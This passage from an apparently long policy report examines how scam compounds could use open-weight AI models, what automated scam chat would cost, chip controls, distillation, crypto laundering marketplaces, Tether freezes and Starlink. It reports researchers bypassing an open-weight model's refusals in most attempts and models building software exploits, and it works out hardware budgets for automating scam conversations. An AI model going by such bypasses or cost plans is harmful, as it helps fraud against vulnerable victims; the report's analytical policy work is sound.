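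For scam chat, the lag behind today's best models matters less than whether a downloadable model is good enough. The agent that won volunteers' trust in Gressel and colleagues' study ran mainly on a model from February 2025. Even the longest lag above, ten months, would put an open-weight equivalent at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year, which would bring an equivalent to gaming computers by early 2026. The match may be imperfect, because test scores don't measure warmth or patience in conversation.

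### Who can train a capable model, and when

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities spread from the richest developers to everyone else. Suppose a developer spends i dollars on computing to train a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines how well the resulting model performs. Putting the two together gives

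performance = f(i)

where f improves every year, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

Reaching any given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance each year (the performance effect), so the largest spenders keep moving ahead. New abilities therefore appear first in the largest spenders' models and later in those of smaller developers.

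How much later depends on how fast costs fall. If the cost of matching a model falls by a factor of g each year, a developer with budget B can match a model that originally cost C after

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g) years

Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor (g) of about 3.8 a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the cost of training language models fell at the same rate, a syndicate with $100,000 could train an equivalent model after about five years, in 2028.

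The syndicate doesn't have to wait that long, because other developers publish their weights. Pilz and colleagues first assume that people can use only the models they train themselves, then drop the assumption and note that a release can't be undone. DeepSeek V3, which anyone could download without paying for its training, nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on SemiAnalysis's composite score in December 2024 (94.1 against 95.5), seven months after GPT-4o came out.

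Pilz and colleagues add that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is hardly more useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further progress adds little. On such tasks, smaller developers catch up with the leaders. Scam chat probably has a ceiling too, since cleverer messages won't do much more to convince a victim who already believes in the romance.

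### What a month of scam chat would cost

This example assumes a workload loosely modelled on Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil's shifts at Tai Chang. Suppose one worker keeps 100 conversations going and sends 40 replies a day in each, for a total of 4,000 replies a day, or 120,000 in 30 days.

AI models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each reply, suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens (its instructions, the fake persona, notes on the victim and recent messages) and writes 50. Over 30 days it reads 240 million tokens and writes 6 million.

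Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026*, a directory that takes its prices from the marketplace OpenRouter, lists Meta's Llama 4 Scout at $0.10 per million tokens read and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 at $0.14. At those prices, reading would cost $24 to $34, and writing would add $6 to $8 if it costs ten times as much per token.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a leading hosted model, in February 2026 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. The newest models may cost more. At full price, Opus 4.6 would cost $1,200 for reading and $150 for writing. AISI paid much less in its tests, about $85 per 100 million tokens, probably because providers give large discounts on text the model has just read. It estimated $46 for GLM-5.2.

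| Model and price | Cost for 30 days | Cost per conversation per day | Share of $10,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout or MiMo-V2.5, full price | $30–$42 | 1.0–1.4 cents | 0.3–0.4% |
| GLM-5.2, at AISI's rate | $113 | 4 cents | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, at AISI's rate | $209 | 7 cents | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, full price | $1,350 | 45 cents | 13% |

The $10,500 is what one scammer would bring in over 30 days at USIP's rate of $350 a day. The captive worker in the earlier invented example cost 40 cents per conversation per day. A leading hosted model at full price costs slightly more than that, which fits what insiders said about API costs. Open-weight models cost far less than the worker.

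The weakest assumption is that the model reads only 2,000 tokens for each reply. After a month of chatting, a conversation is much longer than that, so the software would have to summarise it. If the model instead read 20,000 tokens for each reply, the cost in the cheapest row would rise to between $246 and $344, still only about 3% of what the worker brings in.

The crew could also run the model on its own hardware. A worker who sends 4,000 replies in a 16-hour shift has 14.4 seconds for each. If a $2,000 gaming card reads 2,000 tokens a second and writes 50, a modest speed for a model small enough to fit on it, a reply that requires reading 2,000 tokens and writing 50 takes two seconds. One card can then serve seven workers, and 37 cards could write every message for the 261 people who did first contact and trust-building in the Myanmar division. The cards would cost about $74,000, less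 than those workers bring in during one day at USIP's rate, and would draw about 17 kilowatts, which a small generator can supply. Even if each reply required reading 20,000 tokens, 200 cards would be enough.

### What the controls can reach

The United States has required licences for exporting its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since October 2022. These controls mainly affect training. California's AI law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 29,000 data-centre chips of the kind Nvidia introduced in 2022, which perform about 10^15 operations a second, if training used 40% of that speed. The Myanmar division would need 37 gaming cards to run an open-weight model. Controls on the fastest chips can cover some top gaming cards, but not the many slower ones already in shops and homes.

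Chip controls can still slow the developers whose models scammers might download, though they can't affect the models scammers can already download. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With that share, China has a company within about three months of the best public models. If tighter controls doubled that lag, Chinese open-weight models would be about as far behind as Amazon's Ergo is now.

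Smuggling and renting weaken the controls. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China the previous year, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Taking a few dozen cards across the Moei River by ferry is far easier than smuggling on that scale. Developers can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which rules written for shipped goods don't easily cover.

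To cover rented chips, the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those who train large models that could help with hacking. A customer who rents 29,000 chips for 100 days stands out, and there are few companies to check, but a crew that rents a handful looks like any small business. It could sign up with a shell company or a passport that a compound confiscated, or avoid renting chips by paying a host that runs open-weight models.

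Limits on releasing weights would affect both training and use, because a developer that keeps a model on its own computers can monitor its use and ban users. Only a few companies make strong open-weight models, so there are few release decisions to regulate. But those companies are in the United States, China and France, and a rule in one country would leave companies in the others free to publish. According to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban couldn't have withdrawn Llama 4 Scout or any other model that people had already copied.

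### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer short of chips can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a standard technique called distillation. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models without permission. The agencies allege that the firms extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3.

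Moonshot and Z.ai make some of the best open-weight models. If the accusation is right, scammers can download models derived partly from hosted models whose providers ban scammers.

The agencies allege that a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", gets around American companies' regional restrictions. They also describe bulk purchases of subscriptions that teams share, and software that switches to another route when a company blocks one. The China-based dating studio reached Claude through resellers in much the same way.

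The agencies advise AI companies to look for odd patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would then get worse answers without knowing why.

The advisory says DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which weren't released until August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them to train later versions of V3, but the stated period is still wrong.

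China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations as groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called distillation a neutral technique that companies around the world use, including American ones, some of which have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese firms. Both sides agree that distillation is common but disagree about whether these companies broke rules to do it. The ministry did not address the proxies in its reply.

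Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) offers evidence that doesn't depend on either government's statements. Reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs, a practice called distillation. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Either way, distillation makes chip controls less effective because it reduces the computing power a developer needs.

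### Do criminals use open-weight models?

Compounds probably run some AI on their own machines already, since the face-swapping software on their laptops may well work without a remote provider.

The evidence suggests that compounds use hosted models for chat. Insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study described using ChatGPT, and their managers had barred Chinese models for fear of surveillance. That fear makes sense for a chatbot that runs in China, but a Chinese model downloaded to a compound's own computer sends nothing to Beijing. Managers who understood this would have many more models to choose from. CloudSeven offered several open-weight models, but it is unclear whether anybody used them.

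The evidence from hackers is better. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's hosted model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The same year Google's threat researchers described malware from a Russian state hacking group that used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to write commands as it ran. The malware reached Qwen through a public hosting service, which could have cut off its access.

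Early reports can also mislead. In August 2025 the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-driven ransomware, which used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University.

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) suggests as a rule of thumb that attackers don't do extra work unless they have to. ChatGPT is easy to use, and bans appear to hinder scammers little, so a compound has no strong reason to set up its own model. Offenders who make AI-generated images of child sexual abuse do have a reason, because the main hosted services refuse their requests. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, has reported since 2023 that these offenders download open-weight image models and run them offline.

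On this reasoning, better detection by OpenAI and Anthropic would push scammers towards open-weight models. In the earlier invented example where accounts last ten days, bans cost about $126 a month per worker. If its staff knew how, a crew could already save money by switching to a cheap open-weight model.

Open-weight use is also harder to detect. OpenAI can report on scammers only if they use its models, and police usually announce arrests and seized phones without naming an AI model. The computers that the Karen National Union seized at Shunda Park could show whether scam crews there had downloaded open-weight models.

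### Computer intrusion, where the lag matters more

Breaking into a well-made program takes much more skill than keeping up an affectionate chat, so a model several months behind the frontier may be unable to do it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them by itself. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

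In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks. Z.ai had trained it to refuse some requests, but the Anthropic researchers got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a stake in the comparison. But The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit.

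Defenders therefore had a head start of about four months. That helps with software because a repaired weakness stays repaired on every computer that installs the update. There is no equivalent fix for people who might fall for a romance scam, so giving defenders a more persuasive model months early would do little to protect them.

The head start protects less than it seems to. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested GLM-5.3 on the web browser Firefox. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes some repairs to its code before they reach users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the repairs to the weaknesses and built attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A person would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read their files and steal their login details. The model was months behind the best, but that didn't matter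 because the repairs were new.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) interprets a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as accepting that governments can no longer keep such abilities from malicious users. Sanabria had seen little evidence that criminals routinely use AI to find unknown weaknesses, and thought known ones still served them well enough. So even if criminals can get a capable model, they may not need it soon.

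Scam crews may find a use for it. At USIP's rate, one worker brings in $1,000 in about three days, and crews already persuade strangers to open links. Stolen login details could let a crew empty some accounts without spending weeks faking a romance. The gain would depend on how much the accounts held and whether banks noticed. None of the compound cases above involved such an attack.

### Who else uses open-weight models

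Mozilla gives three examples of what people can do with models they own instead of rent. In East Africa, a small model stored on farmers' phones can diagnose a cassava plant from its leaves without a signal. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language whose market is too small to attract most companies. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model along with its code and training data. Mozilla, which has its own interest in openness, also argues that the best open-weight models are close to the leading models at a lower price, which matters most where budgets are small.

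Private hosting also protects people. AISI points out that a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending records to the developer, and that the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders benefit too. A small software company without access to Mythos Preview can use GLM-5.3 to look for weaknesses in its own code.

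Countries where scam crews operate could use open-weight models against the crews. A bank in Nigeria or Sri Lanka could run one on its own computers to look for signs of fraud in customers' payment messages, without sending the messages to a company abroad. To restrict releases because of fraud, a government would have to cover models at about the level of early 2025, which millions of people already use. A limit aimed at computer intrusion could start much higher, at models that can build attacks by themselves, and would affect far fewer of these users.

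## Guarantee marketplaces, stablecoins and frozen money

An AI company's bans can't stop a scam crew that runs its own open-weight model, but the crew still has to collect its money. The victim's savings are in a bank, and the operator needs cash for guards, rent and bribes. Much of the trade that converts those savings into cash uses USDT, a dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, and the criminals find one another on Telegram. Tether can freeze coins and Telegram can close channels, and both have done so since 2025. Public blockchains show roughly how the criminals responded.

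### From a victim's bank to the operator

A romance-baiting victim usually buys cryptocurrency on an ordinary exchange and sends it to the scammers as USDT. The bank and the exchange both know the victim's name, and either can stop the payment. Once the coins leave the exchange, investigators can follow them only from one unnamed wallet to the next.

Some victims pay by bank transfer instead. Launderers supply the accounts and give the scammers USDT in return for the money that arrives. *The Tudou Succession* (d'Eon, 2026) lists advertisements for "first- and second-tier" bank cards, which apparently means accounts that receive the victim's payment directly and accounts that the money moves to next.

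The scammers then mix the takings of many victims across many wallets. In June 2025 American prosecutors went to court to keep about 225 million USDT that they had traced through such wallets. The *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia, 2025) attributes the money to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims. That would average about $524,000 each, which is high even for these scams, so some of the coins probably came from victims investigators hadn't identified.

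A laundering network turns the coins into spendable money. Many of these networks are Chinese-speaking, and they have a ready market for dollars because people in China can normally change only $50,000 worth of yuan a year. In a hypothetical example, a scam boss gives a broker 100,000 USDT and collects $95,000 in cash in Phnom Penh. The broker sells the coins to a factory owner in Guangdong, who pays in yuan inside China and uses the coins to buy a flat in Bangkok. No bank has sent money across a border, and the stolen coins have passed to someone who has had no contact with the scammers.

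Some launderers work where police can reach them. The IRS's *Two members of Chinese money laundering network charged with laundering investment fraud* reports two arrests in a case that New York prosecutors brought. The bosses' share may end up in property, casinos or other cryptocurrency, such as the bitcoin that the United States is trying to confiscate from Chen Zhi of Prince Group.

### How a guarantee marketplace works

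A scam boss who gives a stranger 100,000 USDT can't sue if the stranger disappears. Guarantee marketplaces exist to solve this problem, and TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes how they work.

A would-be vendor contacts an administrator and pays a security deposit of thousands of USDT for cybercrime services, and often tens of thousands for laundering. The vendor then gets a chat group under the market's brand and advertises there. When a buyer agrees to a deal, the buyer, the vendor and an administrator move to a shared room. The buyer pays the market, the vendor delivers, and the administrator releases the money. If the vendor cheats, the administrator can compensate the buyer from the deposit.

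The deposit also makes it expensive for a vendor to cheat and come back under a new name. But everyone has to trust the administrators with their coins, and the market has no reason to exist if it loses the deposits.

Vendors there sold nearly everything needed for a scam. The catalogues d'Eon examined offered stolen personal data, phone numbers, ready-made social media accounts, scripts, malware and help with lifting bans on exchange accounts. Some vendors sold tasers and electrified shackles, according to *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, which Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic, wrote for the London think tank RUSI.

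AI tools were among the goods for sale. The Hacker News' *Tudou Guarantee Marketplace* (2026) mentions face-swapping, voice cloning and deepfake impersonation for video calls. It also cites an estimate by Chainalysis, another tracing firm, that vendors of scam technology took in at least $375.9 million in cryptocurrency in 2024. AI vendors supposedly grew at a compound rate of 1,900% a year from 2021 to 2024. At that rate, a vendor that earned $1 million in 2024 would have earned $125 in 2021, so 1,900% is more likely the growth over the whole period.

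Even $375.9 million is small compared with the tens of billions that passed through these markets. Most of the trade was in moving money, a service scammers still need if they get face-swapping programs elsewhere.

### Huione and the American banks

Huione Group began in Cambodia around 2014 as a currency exchange. It grew into a conglomerate that included the payment company Huione Pay, a cryptocurrency exchange and, from 2021, Huione Guarantee, the largest of the marketplaces. RUSI puts Huione Guarantee's lifetime transactions at $31 billion or more and Huione Pay's at $103 billion in USDT. By comparison, Silk Road, the best-known drug market of the 2010s, handled $216 million.

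On 1 May 2025 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed cutting Huione off from American banks. US officials believed it had laundered about $4 billion in criminal money, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). FinCEN made the ban final that October in *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group, as a Foreign Financial Institution* (2025).

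The ban works through correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to send and receive dollars. American banks may not open or keep one for Huione, and they must watch for other foreign banks that pass on its payments. A Cambodian bank that helps Huione therefore risks losing its own access to dollars, which gives it a reason to comply even if Cambodian police do nothing.

The rule doesn't stop USDT transfers, because they don't pass through a correspondent account. Huione also had other ways around it. FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group, a Financial Institution Operating Outside the United States* (2026) says that a company called H-Pay took over Huione Pay's offices, and that by November 2025 H-Pay signs had replaced Huione's. A journalist who contacted a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. At one scam compound, known as #8 Park or Huione Park, the administrators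 made H-Pay the compulsory payment service.

Cambodia had revoked Huione Pay's licence by March 2025, and it licensed H-Pay that June. In December 2025 depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the business suspended payments. Cambodia reportedly revoked H-Pay's licence in April 2026.

In June 2026 FinCEN proposed adding H-Pay to the ban, along with any "successor entity" that acquires Huione's assets or carries on its business under a new name. FinCEN had no data on how often this might happen, so it assumed a 50% chance of a new successor each year. It expects about 129 American financial institutions to spend four hours each adding H-Pay to their checks, or 516 hours in all. Renaming a payment company takes its owners more work than that, since they have to change the signs and get a new licence.

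On the day of the announcement, American authorities also seized a cloud computing account that had hosted systems for Huione's subsidiaries, including the marketplace. Google, Chainalysis and Elliptic had volunteered information, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Seizes Backend Infrastructure Used by the Huione Group*. Telegram had closed the marketplace 13 months earlier, so the seizure may have helped investigators gather evidence more than it disrupted operations.

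### Telegram's bans and where the trade went

On 13 May 2025, Telegram closed thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels, along with those of its rival Xinbi Guarantee. Huione had already renamed its market Haowang Guarantee in October 2024, after bad publicity, and bought a 30% stake in another market, Tudou Guarantee, two months later. After Telegram closed the channels, Huione announced that Haowang would shut down and sent its vendors to Tudou.

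Tudou's activity rose about seventyfold, according to d'Eon. Xinbi reopened on Telegram within days, and more than 30 other markets competed for vendors within weeks. Huione tried to move people to a different app, ChatMe, but few followed. Vendors evidently preferred to stay on a familiar app, even if that meant switching markets.

By late 2025, Tudou and Xinbi together handled nearly $2 billion a month, according to an Elliptic analysis reported by Wired and quoted in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market*. Huione Guarantee had averaged roughly $600 million to $700 million a month over its life, though its monthly volume was surely higher by the end. Elliptic found that the markets as a whole shrank only briefly after the bans, then grew larger than before.

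| Event | Trade before | Trade after | Source for the later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bans Huione Guarantee, May 2025 | $600–700 million a month (lifetime average) | Down nearly 100% | TRM Labs |
| Telegram bans Xinbi, May 2025 | Over $1 billion in the last quarter of 2024 | Daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025 | TRM Labs |
| Tudou closes, by January 2026 | Nearly $2 billion a month for Tudou and Xinbi together | About $1 billion a month for Xinbi alone by mid-2026 | RUSI |
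| US sanctions and new Telegram ban on Xinbi, September 2026 | About $35 million a day | Not yet clear | – |

Blockchain records make criminologists' displacement quotient easier to estimate here than for raids on compounds. For Telegram's 2025 bans, the estimate is −1 (everything moved) or lower, because total marketplace activity recovered and then rose. Part of that rise would probably have happened anyway.

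Tudou's end in the following winter looks different. According to C4ADS, its trade nearly stopped in about December 2025. The Cryptonomist's *Huione-linked tudou guarantee winds down after $130M USDT refunds, says Bitrace* (2026) reported that Tudou refunded more than $130 million to its merchants, starting on 1 January. RUSI attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese police after the fall of Prince Group, whose founder Cambodia sent to China in January. Infosecurity Magazine's *Scam Marketplace Tudou Guarantee Shutters Telegram Ops* noted that Tudou's gambling business was still running.

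The markets Ouyi, Tiancheng and Timi each announced that they had bought what remained of Tudou. d'Eon found that Tiancheng had taken over Tudou's main channels and kept more than 570,000 members. Ouyi had acquired four valuable usernames. Ouyi said it had bought more than 1,800 vendor groups, at a price that works out to $250 each, while Tiancheng claimed to have bought a similar number for about $200 each. Tiancheng also offered Tudou's old vendors three months without fees.

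The trade didn't clearly move with the groups. Xinbi's $35 million a day in mid-2026 is about what it had averaged over the previous year. If it had absorbed all of Tudou's business, it should have been handling nearer $65 million. The missing $30 million a day may have gone to smaller markets that nobody has counted. But some of it may have stopped, which would mean the threat of arrest in China was more effective than Telegram's bans.

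### Xinbi and the actions of September 2026

Xinbi did more business in the year after its 2025 ban than in the year before it. In May 2025, BeInCrypto reported that Elliptic had counted $8.4 billion in transactions on the market since 2022. By mid-2026 the total was $21 billion, and the market had more than half a million users. Telegram told critics that it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they gave Chinese users a way around capital controls. Britain sanctioned Xinbi in March 2026, with no visible effect on its trade.

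The United States acted against Xinbi on 9 September 2026. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) also named two of Xinbi's suppliers. Singapore's SafeW Technology makes the encrypted messaging app to which Xinbi had been moving its vendors since June 2025, and Cambodia's Anwen Technology makes Xinbi's wallet, XinbiPay. Xinbi had prepared these alternatives in case Telegram acted against it again, and Telegram banned it the same day as the U.S. action.

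Officials also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets, with Tether's help. Reddick (2026) reported in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that two of the wallets, holding $12 million, collected payments from vendors. The $52.8 million is about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade, but it is much larger relative to the deposits that make the market work. TRM Labs gives the example of a vendor who deposited 10,500 USDT. If each of Xinbi's more than 4,600 vendors had deposited that much, the total would be about $48 million.

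Xinbi's administrators complained of "arbitrary freezing" and said they would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch, but that the sanctions would make this very difficult.

Vendors may not need it to. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026), published six days after the sanctions, describes a launderer that advertised on both Xinbi and another market, Dabai Guarantee. It also reports that vendors increasingly buy anonymous phone numbers and several usernames for a single Telegram account, which makes the vendors harder to identify and easier for customers to find.

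### How tracing firms arrive at their figures

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell tracing services to banks, exchanges and governments. The companies start from a wallet whose owner they know, look for patterns, such as many small wallets sending their coins to one large wallet, and label the group as a single business.

Tracing a vendor's money is harder when the vendor uses a wallet supplied by the marketplace. TRM Labs explains that coins then move inside the market's system, so outsiders see the market's transfers but can't tell whose money is whose. Vendors who publish their own addresses are much easier to follow. Closing a market can therefore help investigators even if the trade continues elsewhere.

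Estimates for the same market vary widely. d'Eon puts Huione Guarantee's total at more than $27 billion, while RUSI puts it at $31 billion. For Tudou, the totals are $12 billion and $14.6 billion. The Treasury said Xinbi had processed over $24 billion, but TRM Labs puts the figure at more than $36 billion in *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026).

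TRM Labs seems to add the money entering Xinbi's wallets to the money leaving them, which would count a dollar that does both twice. In both of its reports, the total is about twice the inflow, which was $17 billion in September. That inflow is lower than the Treasury's figure of $24 billion. The Treasury's figure is not clearly an independent check, because Elliptic gives the same number and helped the Secret Service with the seizures.

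The totals don't measure what scammers stole, either. They can include deposits, refunds, gambling and ordinary currency exchange, and the same stolen coins may pass through several vendors. US officials tied $4 billion to laundering, about 4% of the $103 billion in USDT that Huione Pay processed. The true share is surely higher, because investigators can prove the origin of only some coins, but treating the whole amount as criminal would be just as wrong. Changes over time in one firm's count are more reliable than the totals, as long as the firm hasn't labelled many new wallets in between.

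### How Tether freezes coins, and how much

USDT is recorded by a program on a blockchain, and Tether controls that program. Tether can add a wallet to a blocklist, which leaves the coins visible but stops anyone from moving them. It can also cancel the frozen coins without the owner's private key and issue new ones to a wallet that a government controls. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this.

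Scammers protect their takings mainly by moving them quickly. A transfer on the Tron network becomes final in about a minute, and a romance-baiting victim may not realise for weeks that the investment was fake. By then the coins have usually reached a launderer. Even a freeze already under way can be too slow, because Tether's process on Tron takes two steps, a request and a confirmation, and both are public. The compliance firm AMLBot reported in May 2025 that wallet owners had moved more than $78 million in the gap between the two steps since 2017. In one case the gap lasted 44 minutes.

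IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026) put the strike force's freezes and seizures above $580 million in February. U.S. Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* later gave $700 million, not all of it necessarily in USDT. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, so the authorities had frozen or seized at most about a tenth of one year's reported losses. The real share is probably smaller, because some of the money came from earlier years and many victims never report.

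Criminals like Tron, even though Tether can freeze USDT there too, because it is fast and cheap and the brokers who pay out cash already accept it. The vendor who deposited 10,500 USDT first sent 2.8 USDT to check the address, which would make little sense if each transfer cost $10. The markets also sell "TRON energy", which users spend on transfers to avoid higher fees.

USDD also runs on Tron, so Xinbi can keep Tron's speed and low fees. Its customers will have more trouble, because they need a broker willing to take a less common coin, and changing USDD back into USDT exposes the money to Tether again.

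### What freezes cost an operator

The site-choice inequality can show how much freezing would have to catch before it changed an operator's plans. If f is the share of takings that the authorities freeze, the expected profit is

V(1 − q)(1 − f) − c

In the invented example, the expected profit was $13 million at the haven site and $7 million at the regulated one. If f is 10%, the haven site makes 18 × 0.9 − 5 = $11.2 million and the regulated one makes 8 × 0.9 − 1 = $6.2 million, so both are still good businesses. At 60%, each makes $2.2 million and the haven no longer offers an advantage. The haven site loses money once f passes 72%.

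Freezing takes a share of revenue, so it costs an operator more where protection lets it keep more, whereas a higher price for AI would cost both sites the same. Freezing even 10% of revenue would take far more than the 1.2% that account bans cost in the earlier example, where accounts last ten days.

When Tether freezes coins, the loss falls on whoever holds them, which may be a launderer or a factory owner in Guangdong rather than the compound's operators. A launderer who expects to lose 10% of the coins can charge the scammers more, which passes the cost on to the compound. A launderer who can sell the coins quickly has less reason to raise the price.

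Payments are a better place to stop scams than AI models because every scam needs them, including those that use no AI, and because one company can stop any USDT transfer in the world if it knows the wallet in time. But operators have substitutes for USDT. Vendors on the marketplaces already trade in bank accounts, cash, gift cards and casino credit, and USDD will work for some customers. Each substitute probably costs more or reaches fewer people, though the profits above suggest that operators could absorb a modest extra cost.

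Freezing works best on coins that are not being moved. Tudou returned $130 million in deposits to its merchants over days or weeks while analysts watched, and the refunds appear to have gone through. Freezing deposits like these would take money from vendors before they laundered the next victim's savings, and would give vendors in other markets reason to doubt that their own deposits were safe.

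### Lawful users

Huione Pay also had customers who weren't criminals. Thousands of people were locked out of their money when it suspended operations on 1 December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Huione Pay Shutdown Strands Users Worldwide* (2025), and its repayment plan could make some of them wait until mid-2027. FinCEN's estimate of the burden covers American institutions' paperwork but leaves out these depositors. Anyone who had to use H-Pay inside #8 Park, including workers who couldn't leave, could have lost money too.

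Innocent people can also receive stolen coins. A shopkeeper in Lagos who accepts USDT can't tell whether it came from a scam, and Tether can freeze it without a court hearing. The owner then has to persuade Tether, or the police who asked for the freeze, to release the money, and those police may be in another country. In 2025 Riverstone Consultancy sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police, alleging that the police hadn't followed the proper procedure.

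Stablecoins matter most to people with few alternatives. They protect savings in countries with high inflation and make it cheaper to send wages home. Telegram's point about China also has some merit, since a family that moves its savings abroad may break Chinese currency rules without defrauding anyone. Robinson wants governments to require Tether to find and freeze wallets that trade on guarantee markets. Such a rule would freeze some of these families' money along with the launderers'. It would also give governments a tested way to ask Tether to freeze a dissident's savings.

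## Satellite internet, network providers and the duties of suppliers

A crew can run its own chatbot and switch to another stablecoin, but it can't defraud anyone online without an internet connection. Chat needs little bandwidth. A worker who sends 4,000 replies of 200 characters a day, roughly the workload assumed earlier, produces less than a megabyte of text, though apps add more data around it. Face-swapped video calls need far more bandwidth, so a slow connection would disrupt them long before it stopped the chat.

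### From Thai cables to rooftop dishes

The compounds around Myawaddy used to rely on Thai phone masts and cross-border cables. In May 2024, according to the Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?*, Thailand's telecoms regulator began reviewing the masts to stop them serving the Myanmar side. The wider cuts of February 2025 also covered the cables.

Operators turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. A rooftop dish exchanges data with satellites in low orbit, which can relay it to a ground station in another country, so neither Thailand nor Myanmar's junta can stop the service by cutting a cable. SpaceX, however, can tell roughly where each dish is and switch it off. The Japan Times (2025) reported nearly 80 dishes on a single roof at KK Park.

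Phone data from the anti-trafficking group IJM showed 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier. The Thai cuts probably sped up a change that had already begun. The Stimson Center sees the growth as a response to the cuts, but the earlier figure predates them by ten months, and an investigation published just after them found Starlink already common in the compounds.

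Starlink ranked 56th among Myanmar's internet providers in late April 2025 and first every day from 3 July to 1 October, according to the Taipei Times, which used data from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. By the time of Protos' *Starlink a lifeline for Myanmar scam compounds, report*, it had slipped to second in a fragmented market, with 12.37% against the leader's 13.7%.

Most Starlink users in Myanmar are probably civilians. An estimated 13 million people there rely on the service, according to Fulcrum's *The Humanitarian Costs of Starlink’s Policy*. The highest Thai estimate for the compounds along the Moei was 100,000 people, less than 1% of that number. Even if Starlink had only 1.3 million users in Myanmar, the compounds would account for about 8% of them. Scam workers may use more data than most people, since they are online for up to 16 hours a day.

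### SpaceX's cut-offs

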